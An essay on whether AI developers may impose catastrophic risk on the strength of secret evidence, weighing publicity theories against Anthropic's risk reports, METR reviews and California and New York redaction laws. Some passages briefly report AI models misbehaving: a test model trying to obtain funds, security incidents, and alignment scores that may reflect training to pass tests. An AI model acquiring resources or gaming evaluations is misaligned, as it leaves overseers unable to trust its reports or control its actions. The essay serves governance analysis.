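# Secret and proprietary evidence as grounds for imposing catastrophic risk

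## What publicity asks for and why evidence about catastrophic risk is kept secret

Secret evidence is evidence that someone relies on for a decision and withholds from the people the decision affects. Governments have long relied on it in matters of war, weapons and intelligence, where one choice can put a whole population in danger. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, now rely on it too. They test a model for the ability to cause harm on a very large scale, judge the danger small enough to carry on, and publish that judgement with only part of the evidence behind it. Political philosophers call the opposing demand for openness publicity. They disagree about whether it covers only the principle someone acts on, or also the reasons for a particular act, or even the facts behind those reasons.

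In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to make such a judgement about whether Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, above all research into AI itself. By "catastrophic risk" Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and it thought that automated research might in the worst case end with humanity losing control over civilisation. A risk report sets out a developer's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low".

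Anthropic's reason was that the model could not yet do the work, and it described how it had checked. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard part of a public set of software problems. It came close to the maximum score on most tasks in an internal suite of machine-learning problems. On another internal suite, which includes scaled-down versions of projects by Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 below which the test would have ruled out equivalence with an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also reported that none of the 16 technical staff it surveyed thought the model more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level colleague within three months, even with better tooling.

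An outsider can read all this and still be unable to check it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw some of the unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the argument "relies substantially on non-public evidence", namely the internal test suites, the survey, and internal monitoring for signs that AI progress was speeding up. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

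By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic published one version of that month's risk report and shared a private version with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

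### Four layers of a decision

Four parts of a decision like Anthropic's can each be public or secret: the decision itself, the reason for it, the method of assessment, and the evidence. In February Anthropic announced its decision to go on developing and deploying models, and defended it as passing "a societal cost-benefit test". It gave the model's limited abilities as the reason. It also outlined the method, including the 0.6 threshold, and disclosed that this number rested on the judgement of the person who designed the suite. It did not publish the tasks in the two internal suites, the model's attempts at them, or the individual survey answers, which made up most of the evidence. It summarised these in a few lines of a table.

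A decision can therefore be public on the first three layers while the last, the evidence, stays secret. The line between method and evidence is not perfectly sharp (Anthropic paraphrased its main survey question in public and gave METR the full list in private), but it matters a good deal in practice. Someone who knows only the method can ask whether 16 people are enough or whether 0.6 is a sensible threshold, but cannot find out whether the tasks resembled real research or how the model failed.

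There are other ways for one layer to be public while another is secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Publicity* gives the example of a state planning a raid on a local mafia. Everyone may know and approve of the reason for the raid, but the state cannot announce the date because the mafiosi would hide. The entry also describes officials who refuse a citizen's request for a document and will not say on what ground, since the ground would reveal the contents. In that case the decision is public but the reason is not. Anthropic's February report has a small example of partial secrecy. One entry in its table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can see that something is missing but have no title indicating its subject.

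Sometimes even the decision is secret for a while. Anthropic made a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available inside the company on 24 February 2026 but did not announce it until 7 April.

Outsiders who press a developer for more information often want the underlying evidence. For example, the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about three security incidents that the company had found among 141,006 test runs. The letter listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered: which models and kinds of test the runs covered, what prompts the models had received, what their written-out reasoning contained, and how close a model that tried to obtain funds had come to succeeding. Settling such questions requires the records rather than a better summary.

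### Three kinds of secret evidence

Capability data are test results and internal records that show what a model can do. The gap between insiders' and outsiders' access to these data is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer usually uses its most advanced model internally for weeks or months before any release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Some models may never be released, so they would never undergo the outside testing and public scrutiny that accompany a launch.

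One such model is the "Model 2" of the August report, which Anthropic did not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it scored roughly 1.5 points above the company's Mythos 5 on an internal capability index, with wide error bars, and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. Some of the evidence an outsider might have asked for therefore did not exist. Anthropic also cut one incident from the August report altogether. Claude had rated that incident among the most informative about the model's alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version.

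One reason to withhold capability data is that some of them are an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread would itself cause harm. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report, it said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse. It gave a similar reason for the cuts in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said the full version contained information that could enable "threat actors", along with company secrets and some unfinished analyses. The same worry applies to defences against a company's own staff. Delaney and colleagues think a public account of those defences would show a malicious insider how to get around them, so they would send it to regulators in a confidential annex.

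Other reasons for secrecy have to do with competitors. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), figures on how a developer divides its computing power could alert rivals to a new training run well before release, and a visible shift of that power towards internal use could push those rivals to speed up their own automated research. The paper also mentions that a company may not want people to learn how much its models do with little human oversight, which is more a motive for secrecy than a justification of it. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of the real risks of disclosure by publishing summaries and showing the details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

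Trade secrets are information that is valuable to a company because its rivals do not have it, such as training methods, research plans and internal workflows. They overlap with capability data, since a record of what a model did for its makers often also shows how they work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study how far AI was accelerating the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Some were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

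Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the missing material. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

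This reason serves both public safety and the company's commercial interests. If fast AI progress is dangerous, whatever speeds up a rival makes everybody less safe, and silence protects the public. Anthropic has some claim to mean this, since its chief executive, as White pointed out, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". But a company with no such worries would guard the same pages just as closely because they are worth money, and nobody outside can tell from a blacked-out passage which consideration decided the matter. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, took the less charitable view that White's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety. He asked again, this time for a copy in confidence, and set 11 December as the date.

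Classified information is what a state forbids its officials and contractors to reveal. In intelligence work, the usual argument for classification is that disclosure would expose sources and methods. If a government publishes an intercepted call to show that a neighbour is arming, the neighbour learns that the line is tapped and stops using it, so the government knows less the next time. Naming an informant can get the informant killed. States also have military reasons for secrecy, such as keeping an enemy from learning where the weapons are. In principle, classification need not be permanent, since a state can declassify a file once the danger has passed or show it earlier to selected readers. A company can keep a trade secret for as long as it manages to, and it alone decides what to treat as one.

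### The question

Publicity requires that the grounds of a decision be open to the people it affects. Hypothetical publicity, a weaker requirement with roots in Immanuel Kant's work, requires only that the decision could survive publication, even if no one publishes it. Second-order publicity requires that the rules for keeping secrets be public and publicly defended.

For Opus 4.6, publicity would have required Anthropic to publish the research tasks and the survey answers. Hypothetical publicity would have let it keep both secret, as long as its decision would have withstood scrutiny if everyone had read them. Second-order publicity would have required it to publish its rules for what to redact and defend them publicly.

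If whoever exposes people to a catastrophic risk owes them a justification, can evidence that those people are not allowed to see provide it? "The model is too weak to do this" justifies continuing only if it is true, and most of the evidence that would show this stayed inside the company. A state that goes to war on the basis of a secret intercept is in the same position towards its citizens.

The literature already treats this as a problem of legitimacy for states. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, for example, examines whether secret uses of power can be a legitimate exercise of democratic authority. Whether private companies owe the public a justification is disputed, since Kant's test and much of the later work concern public authorities. The question here is what would follow if they do.

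People have given four main answers to the question of what publicity requires. The strictest is that the evidence itself must be public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, defends a version of this for outside investigators of AI companies, arguing that they should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that readers can form their own views. A more permissive answer, which draws on the defence of secrecy in Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (2010), is that evidence may stay secret so long as the rules for withholding it are public and someone has to defend them. A third is to have trusted inspectors examine the evidence on the public's behalf, much as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The fourth, the necessity argument, is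 that secrecy is legitimate when it is the only way to protect a vital public interest.

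## The view that evidence for imposing a risk must be public

Kant set out his test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on how states might stop going to war. He held that actions affecting the rights of others are unjust if "their maxim is not consistent with publicity". A maxim is the principle a person acts on, which is roughly what they mean to do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. "Keep treaties until they become inconvenient" is an example.

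A maxim fails Kant's publicity test if making it public would defeat its purpose or set everyone against it. Kant thought such universal and predictable opposition could come only from the injustice with which the maxim threatens everyone. Most of his examples are of maxims that defeat themselves. A state that announced it would break its promises whenever its survival was at stake would find no allies. A state that announced it would attack any neighbour strong enough to oppress it would bring on the war it feared, because the neighbour would strike first. Kant criticized politicians who treated a rival's probable future strength as a legal ground for destroying it.

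He added a second, affirmative principle, that a maxim is both just and politically sound if it can achieve its purpose only by being made public. He reasoned that an aim someone can reach only in the open depends on the public's trust, so it has to fit what the public wants and respect its rights. He left the full argument for another occasion. As it stands, the principle is doubtful, since a tyrant's threats also need publicity to frighten people.

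### Where Kant's test fails

One standard fault of the publicity test is that a strong enough power can announce an injustice and still carry it out. Kant himself warned that passing the test does not make a maxim just, since "no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans". In his discussion of rebellion, the rebels fail the test because they would have to hide their intentions, while a ruler with irresistible force can openly promise death to every ringleader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the stronger a despot is, therefore, the more maxims will pass. Similarly, a company that no law or rival can stop could announce that it was about to risk everyone's lives and still go ahead.

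The opposite fault is that some legitimate plans fail if announced. The police raid on the mafia is one example, and an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the date of a currency devaluation and the hiding place of a writer under unjust threat. The obvious remedy is to state the maxim more generally. A government can publish the principle that it hides threatened writers without publishing where they are.

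Nobody has a rule for how general a maxim should be, and almost any policy can pass the publicity test if its maxim is general enough. The encyclopedia gives the example of courts whose real aim is to keep the peace, but which let people believe the aim is justice because people then accept verdicts more readily. Publishing that maxim would defeat its purpose. But the same courts also fall under a more general maxim, "let people mistake one legitimate goal for another when this serves the real one best", which could be published without that effect.

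The philosopher David Luban suggested a repair, which the encyclopedia considers sound. Self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if the people who frustrate the plan act at least partly on good moral grounds. Gangsters who flee a raid have no such grounds, but citizens who would block a dangerous experiment if they heard of it might. This improves the test, but someone now has to find out whether the citizens' grounds are good, and the answer may depend on the evidence.

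### How secret evidence passes the test

Suppose a frontier developer acts on the maxim "Carry on developing a model if internal tests show that the risk is very low, and withhold any details that would help rivals or criminals." The developer could publish this maxim without defeating its purpose, and a reasonable public might well accept it. But Kant's test covers only the maxim, and whether the internal tests really did show a very low risk is a question of fact about one model. A developer that ran those tests carelessly would therefore pass Kant's test just as a careful one would.

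The test could be extended to the evidence, requiring that the decision would survive if everyone read the whole file. This is more demanding, but only people who have read the file can tell whether a decision meets it. While the file is secret, those are mostly the people who made the decision, and everyone else has to take their word for it. Actual publicity removes that dependence. Luban also thought it was the best way to meet the hypothetical standard, because officials are more likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if they expect to face it.

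### Rawls's levels of publicity

The nearest philosophical model for a requirement that reaches the evidence comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he described three levels of publicity in a well-ordered society, meaning one that a shared idea of justice effectively governs:

- Citizens accept the same principles of justice, know that others accept them too, and can see that their main institutions live up to them.
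- Citizens broadly agree on the general beliefs behind those principles, such as beliefs about human nature and about how institutions work, and can support them with methods of inquiry that they share.
- The full justification of the principles is available to anyone who wants to follow it, although many people may never do so.

The level that bears on evidence covers general beliefs and methods of inquiry. Rawls used "shared methods" to mean common sense and the uncontroversial methods and conclusions of science. He also wanted principles that people could apply with information they can get. This was one reason he judged a society by how it distributes things like income and opportunities rather than welfare, which nobody can measure accurately.

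Rawls applied these ideas to principles of justice, and applying them to a single decision about risk extends them fairly far. According to the entry on publicity in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (2014), he wanted a conception of justice to be public because he thought of society as a cooperative venture, and people can cooperate in his sense only if they understand the terms and what justifies them. The result of a test on an AI model is not one of those terms. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls also wrote that judges, legislators, chief executives of government, other officials and candidates for office should explain their positions on fundamental political questions by appeal to a reasonable conception of justice, but he did not include company directors.

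There is still a case for the extension. Rawls cared about publicity partly because people cannot opt out of the basic institutions of their society, which shape their whole lives, and they cannot opt out of a catastrophe either. But applied literally, his standard would exclude even a fully published test of how dangerous an AI model is, because the methods for measuring this are themselves controversial. A defender of the strict view has to settle for the weaker requirement that anyone be able to examine and dispute the evidence.

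### The strict argument

The strict view then comes to this:

1. Whoever imposes a grave risk on other people owes them a justification.
2. The people at risk must be able to examine that justification and reject it.
3. People cannot examine and reject a conclusion without its evidence.
4. So someone who imposes a grave risk on the strength of secret evidence still owes the people at risk a justification.

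The conclusion follows from the premises, but it establishes only an obligation. A prohibition requires the further premise that nobody may impose a grave risk while that obligation is unmet.

One objection to the claim that a justification is owed at all is that people constantly put each other at risk without explaining themselves, as drivers do. The word "grave" excludes some of these everyday risks, and driving is also subject to public rules, with accident figures published by governments. A developer can make a stronger objection, that it isn't really imposing the risk because a less careful rival would build the same model if it stopped. That may be true, but it is a factual claim about the rival and about which of the two is safer, so a developer that makes it has already begun to justify itself and needs evidence. If private companies also owe the public a justification, the strict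 view has to base that duty on the size of the harm rather than on public office. This seems reasonable, since people who die in a reactor accident lose the same thing whether a ministry or a company ran the plant.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, is a more serious opponent of the requirement that people be able to examine and reject the justification. He held that an act could be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, and that it was best to keep this doctrine itself fairly quiet. On his view, good enough consequences justify an act even if nobody else can examine the reasoning. Luban replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the ignorance of the many matters only if their leaders are less ignorant. Whether they are depends on how a society picks its leaders, and it may pick them no better than at random. So people need at least some reason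 to think that those who put them at risk are better judges than they are.

Another argument for examination appeals to political autonomy, the interest people have in understanding and endorsing the constraints they live under. Critics such as the philosopher Joseph Raz doubt that this interest is strong enough to stop a government from acting on sound reasons. Even philosophers who think political power needs a public justification disagree about what kind of reasons it requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, consensus theorists require reasons that everyone shares or can access, while convergence theorists accept different reasons for different people, as long as each point of view has good grounds of its own. A secret test result would not meet the consensus standard. Under the convergence standard, one citizen might accept the risk from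 a new model because she trusts the company's record, and another because he hopes for the medicines it could help discover, and neither would need to see a test. But when the risk falls on everyone, many people will have no such grounds.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for doubting that justice always needs a standard people can check. In Britain during the Second World War, everyone was expected to "do his bit", though no one could have said exactly how much that was. Cohen thought honest effort was enough. One possible reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that checking matters more as people's burdens grow relative to the benefits. A developer that promises enormous benefits could still escape checking on this view, since enormous benefits are what excuse the lack of checking in the wartime case. But it would have to show that the benefits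 are likely, which also requires evidence.

The claim that people cannot examine a conclusion without its evidence is the easiest premise to attack. Airline passengers board without reading the manufacturer's test data, and nobody thinks the airline has wronged them. But they can look at decades of flights and published accident investigations, and no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Partial evidence also allows some examination, since readers could question parts of Anthropic's February report without seeing the rest. So the premise is false if it means that people cannot examine a conclusion at all when they have only part of its evidence. It is much more plausible if it means that they can examine a conclusion only as far as the published evidence lets them reach it for themselves.

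### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued that outside scientists will generally have to trust that investigators are not lying about what they found, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If a report gives only its conclusion, readers have to trust the investigators on both counts. If it lays out the observations, readers mostly have to trust the investigators' honesty, and an investigator caught inventing observations has much more to lose than one who merely misjudged them.

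She published the essay on 25 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had just reported slowing some of their training after models misbehaved in a series of incidents, and people in the industry were discussing how outsiders could verify promises to slow down. Cotra thought this put "the cart before the horse". Companies' claims about losing control of AI were too vague to confirm or refute, and no company had made public claims covering all the important questions. There was also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test might only mean that training had taught the model to do well on such tests. She wanted investigators to produce far more evidence.

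She listed three benefits of publishing it, the first being that companies would learn from each other. To work towards common standards, a company needs to know what its competitors do in enough detail to try it on its own systems. Sharing such details privately is socially and legally awkward, so competitors learn about each other mostly from what they publish, and they currently don't publish enough detail. Kant's affirmative principle fits this case rather well, since companies can hardly reach shared standards in secret.

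The second is that scientists outside the companies could take a fuller part in discussions of standards. At the moment they know too little to contribute much. They would also bring different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they stand to gain much less from speed than the companies do. Cotra expects that their involvement would lead the industry to strike a different balance between speed and safety.

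The third benefit is that readers could judge the investigators. If an evaluator examines a company and publishes only a verdict, nobody else can tell whether it did a good job. If it has to explain its evidence and methods, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. This benefit matters most to the strict argument, because without it the public would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which it could no more check than the company's.

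Cotra admits that the ideal is unattainable because investigators have limited time and companies insist on redactions to protect their intellectual property. Her example is METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts, and "certainly not" its code. She still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as" her own. She may be right, but readers would need the prompts and code to rerun the analysis and check.

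Her case is practical, so someone who denies that companies owe the public anything could still accept all of it. For the same reason, it supports a weaker conclusion than the strict argument does. She asks for as much evidence as possible but does not say that a developer must stop when that amount is too small, as it may have been in METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic.

### Most people cannot assess the evidence

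Hardly anyone can tell from model transcripts whether an AI system could do a researcher's job. Governments sometimes refuse to release technical documents out of a similar concern that the public might misread them.

Publishing technical evidence is useful even if most people can't assess it, because rival experts can. If Anthropic had published its internal research tasks, a computer scientist with no stake in the company could have said whether they resembled real research, and anyone who disagreed could have said so. The public would only need to follow the argument between them. Publication also differs from review by experts the developer has picked, because nobody controls who finds the mistake. John Stuart Mill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought publicity useful even before an unqualified audience. He argued that it makes a person decide before acting "what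 he shall say if called to account for his actions", and that a small honest minority in the audience can be enough to restrain the rest.

The reply has two weaknesses. Experts can read the record of a test on an unreleased model but cannot repeat the test, so they may miss whatever the record omits. They will also disagree, and where there is no settled method, the public may be unable to tell who is right. Even then, people would learn that a rating of "very low" was disputed, which they could not have learned from the rating alone.

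### Some disclosure causes harm

Publishing a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might itself help someone make one. Such information hazards are a difficulty for the strict view, but a smaller one than they seem, because the view requires a developer either to publish enough evidence to justify a risk or not to impose it. A developer can therefore keep dangerous evidence secret, as long as it doesn't rely on that evidence to expose people to a grave risk.

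This view still lets developers withhold a fair amount. A developer can cut the dangerous steps from a transcript and publish the rest, if what remains supports the conclusion by itself. It can also publish how often a safeguard failed without revealing how the safeguard works. Withheld evidence could not count in favour of taking the risk, but it could still count against it, since a developer that discovers a new danger in secret has good reason to stop even if it cannot tell anyone why.

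The strict view also need not require publishing the minutes of internal debates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), who found that expert advisers concerned about their careers are less likely to voice dissent when the bank publishes its discussions. Staff who doubt that a model is safe might keep quiet for the same reason. Outsiders need the test records and the survey answers, and the answers can be published without names.

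Delay is harder for the strict view to allow, because the evidence must come out while the decision is still open. States often declassify files years later, which helps historians and may restrain officials who care about their reputations. But by then people cannot reject a risk that someone has already taken with their lives, and after the worst kind of catastrophe there might be nobody left to read the files. Showing the evidence in confidence to a few chosen readers does not satisfy even a relaxed version of the view, because the people at risk still cannot examine it.

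Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold evidence than information hazards. If publication would only cost the company money, the company is asking other people to bear a grave risk they cannot examine so that it can keep an advantage. Anthropic's worry about speeding up other developers is harder to dismiss, but a developer with that worry can also decline to take the risk.

The strict view is harder to defend when not acting is also dangerous. A government may learn from an informant that an attack is coming, but be unable to show its evidence without revealing the informant. Doing nothing leaves the population exposed to the attack, while acting may expose it to a war on grounds it cannot inspect. A defender of the strict view can insist that the government not act, and accept that people may die as a result. Alternatively, the defender can allow an exception for emergencies, but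 then has to say who decides what counts as one.

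## The view that evidence may stay secret if the rules for withholding it are public

A government can deal with part of the informant problem long before any attack threatens. It can tell citizens that it will hide informants' identities, why it will do so, who makes that decision, and how long the secret will last. Citizens can then argue about the rule, and vote out the people who made it, without anyone learning an informant's name. This approach is called second-order publicity, and its best-known defender is the American political theorist Dennis Thompson, whose essay *Democratic Secrecy* appeared in 1999.

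### Thompson's dilemma

Thompson saw the conflict over secrecy as one within democracy, whereas other arguments often set democracy against something outside it, usually national security. Citizens need to know what officials are doing and why in order to hold them to account. But they also want some policies that would fail if everyone knew the details, and some decisions that nobody could reach in public. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen 2009) quotes Thompson as saying that in such cases "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process".

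For example, most taxpayers want the tax office to look harder at suspicious returns, but they would be foolish to want it to publish the signs it looks for. Publishing the tasks in a test of AI models causes a similar problem. The tasks may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well because they have already seen the answers. So a developer may have a good reason to keep its tasks secret even if it has no bad results to hide.

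In *Why states have no right to privacy, but may be entitled to secrecy*, Mokrosinska (2018) reports Thompson's view that citizens cannot authorise a policy they know nothing about or hold anyone responsible for it. One remedy is to disclose the secret later, when its classification expires or a periodic review releases the file. Mokrosinska shares the strict view's reservation that citizens can then find out who did wrong but have little chance to put it right.

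Another remedy is to disclose part of the secret now, for instance by publishing a general policy and withholding the details of its use. Thompson conceded in an earlier book that people who judge a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular application. Almost everyone would agree that a company may hide instructions for making a weapon, but people are much more likely to disagree about whether a given table of test results amounts to such instructions.

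Thompson therefore also wanted the secrecy itself to be publicly justified. Officials should admit to keeping secrets, give their reasons in terms of general policies, and disclose the process for adopting and carrying out secret policies. Citizens who know this can object to the secrecy, even though they cannot object to the contents. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, another paper by Mokrosinska, finds a separate appeal to necessity in Thompson's essay, so his argument did not depend only on public justification.

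A blinded drug trial is the most attractive example of this idea. The patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, because telling them would spoil the trial. But they know that this is being kept from them, why, and when they will find out, and they agree to take part on those terms. People don't generally think the researchers have wronged them. If people can reasonably accept a risk to their own bodies without knowing a crucial fact, then the strict view that they must always be able to examine the evidence is too demanding.

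The comparison with clinical trials has limits, though. A patient can refuse to join a trial or leave it, but a population exposed to a dangerous AI model has no way to leave. Large trials also often have an independent committee that sees the hidden results and can recommend stopping. The population may have no such committee, and would then have only the published rule to rely on.

### Mokrosinska's argument from authority

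Thompson accepted that citizens' ignorance of a secret policy threatens its democratic authority, and he proposed publicity about secrecy as the remedy. Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, thinks this ignorance doesn't threaten the policy's authority. Most defenders of state secrecy argue from consequences, either weighing its benefits against its harms or treating it as an exception to democracy that necessity forces on a state. Mokrosinska wanted to defend it on democratic principles instead.

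Mokrosinska begins with what it means to have authority. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left binds drivers because the legislature passed it, and a law telling them to drive on the right would have bound them just as well. Philosophers call this kind of authority "content-independent", and she thinks democracies need it because their citizens disagree about justice. If people obeyed only the laws whose merits convinced them, the same disagreements would return and they couldn't coordinate.

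She therefore argues that citizens authorise a state's power to make decisions under certain rules, rather than the content of each decision. Whether they know the content doesn't affect a decision's authority, so they can authorise policies whose content they don't know, even when the state has hidden it from them. They need to know only a policy's pedigree, meaning that the right body made it by the right procedure.

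The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that secrecy undermines a state's right to rule, because people who do not know what their state is doing can neither agree nor disagree with it. He also asked how a secret command could guide anyone's behaviour, which is the purpose of authority. Mokrosinska replies that many secret policies are not meant to guide citizens. A programme for gathering foreign intelligence, for example, guides intelligence officers, who know about it.

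A state's secrets are still not a private matter. Mokrosinska compares the state to a stockbroker managing a client's savings. The broker uses her own judgement, but if she loses the money, she cannot tell the client that her investments were none of his business. A right to secrecy, unlike a right to privacy, comes from the people who are not told the secret. If a woman asks a friend not to tell her the plans for her birthday party, the friend may hide a letter about them, and the woman ought not to read it. Citizens grant a state its right to secrecy in a similar way, and they can withdraw it.

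The right also has limits. Citizens may specify which areas the state can classify and under what conditions, and a policy loses its authority if it violates the values, such as justice and equality, that gave people reason to obey. Mokrosinska rejects Thompson's second-order publicity as a condition of authority but keeps it as a means of accountability, so she and Thompson disagree more about the reasons for what governments should do than about the actions themselves.

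The argument is a fairly strong defence of a democratic government's right to decide, but a much weaker defence of any particular decision, because a policy can have all the authority Mokrosinska claims for it and still rest on a false belief about the danger. Also, if a government may impose a grave risk only when the alternative is worse, citizens need the evidence to know whether it has stayed within its authority. Mokrosinska recognises this difficulty and suggests that specialised parliamentary or judicial committees could examine the secret material for them.

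Her argument supports companies even less. Nobody elected Anthropic, and its decision to go on developing a model does not come from a democratic procedure. A legislature could give a company some authority by passing a law that lets it withhold certain information, and several have now done so. But a company that correctly applies such a law has shown only that it was allowed to withhold the evidence, not that it was allowed to impose the risk.

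Mokrosinska's argument concerns a state and its own citizens, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model would not be confined to one country. People in Nigeria have never authorised the California Legislature's decisions, so a Californian rule about redactions cannot bind them in the way she describes, even if the state adopted it democratically.

### Deep and shallow secrets

A public rule about secrecy is of little use if people cannot tell when someone is applying it. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow if members of the public understand that someone is denying them a particular piece of information, and deep if a small group of similarly placed officials hides both the information and the fact that they are hiding it.

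Most secrets fall somewhere between the extremes. Pozen judges a secret's depth by how many people know it exists, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out. A secret programme known only to a few officials in one agency is deeper than one that judges and opposition politicians also know about, even if the public has heard of neither.

Mokrosinska defends only shallow secrets, meaning secrets that the public knows exist. When a state marks a file as classified, it tells citizens not to look for the contents, and they can follow that instruction or challenge it. They can do neither if they don't know the file exists, and they can't demand that anyone account for a programme they have never heard of.

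The obvious counterexample is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The American public knew nothing about it, and many of the people working on it did not know what they were making. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld has argued that a democracy's survival can depend on secrecy. Mokrosinska accepts that such a secret might be justified, but denies that this makes it democratic. Similarly, breaking into a car to get an accident victim to hospital may be justified even though it is still a break-in.

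AI companies' secrets vary in depth as well. The appendix that Anthropic cut from its February report was a shallow secret, because the table of contents still listed it. Claude Mythos Preview was a deeper secret in the weeks after Anthropic first used it internally. Outsiders knew that developers use new models before announcing them, but someone who had not heard of this model could hardly ask about its test results. A test that a developer ran and never mentioned would be a deeper secret still.

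Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that it is hard to file a freedom-of-information request for a record without knowing that it exists. According to the post, Pozen's remedy is general rather than specific disclosure. A developer could follow this advice by publishing a list of every dangerous-capability test it had run on a model, with dates and subjects, while keeping the results secret. The list would reveal very little to a terrorist, but it would let outsiders notice if a test from last year's list was missing from this year's.

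### Redaction rules in California, New York and the European Union

Lawmakers have started writing second-order publicity into AI law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of that risk and the results. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes without human supervision, or escapes control.

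A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is close to what Thompson asked for. The grounds for redaction are public, elected representatives voted on them, and readers are supposed to learn that something is missing and why.

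But the duty to describe a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception makes sense, since even an accurate title for a redacted appendix might give away a secret. It also lets a developer decide for itself to make a shallow secret deeper. Andrea Martinez notes in a law review post that SB 53 permits redactions only for the developer's own trade secrets, but that a developer might claim another law requires it to redact other companies' secrets. She thinks developers cannot be sure which justifications will suffice.

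SB 53 does not require a developer to send the unredacted document to the state. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. The state must also justify its own secrecy in public, because California's constitution requires lawmakers who restrict access to official records to state what interest they are protecting and why it needs protection. In SB 53, the Legislature found that the summaries might contain information that could threaten public safety.

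New York nearly went further. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The final version replaced much of that text with language from the Californian law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027.

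The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same redaction clause as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two laws as identical. The developer again keeps the unredacted document for five years. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. The office may also consider adding reporting or publication requirements beyond those in the statute.

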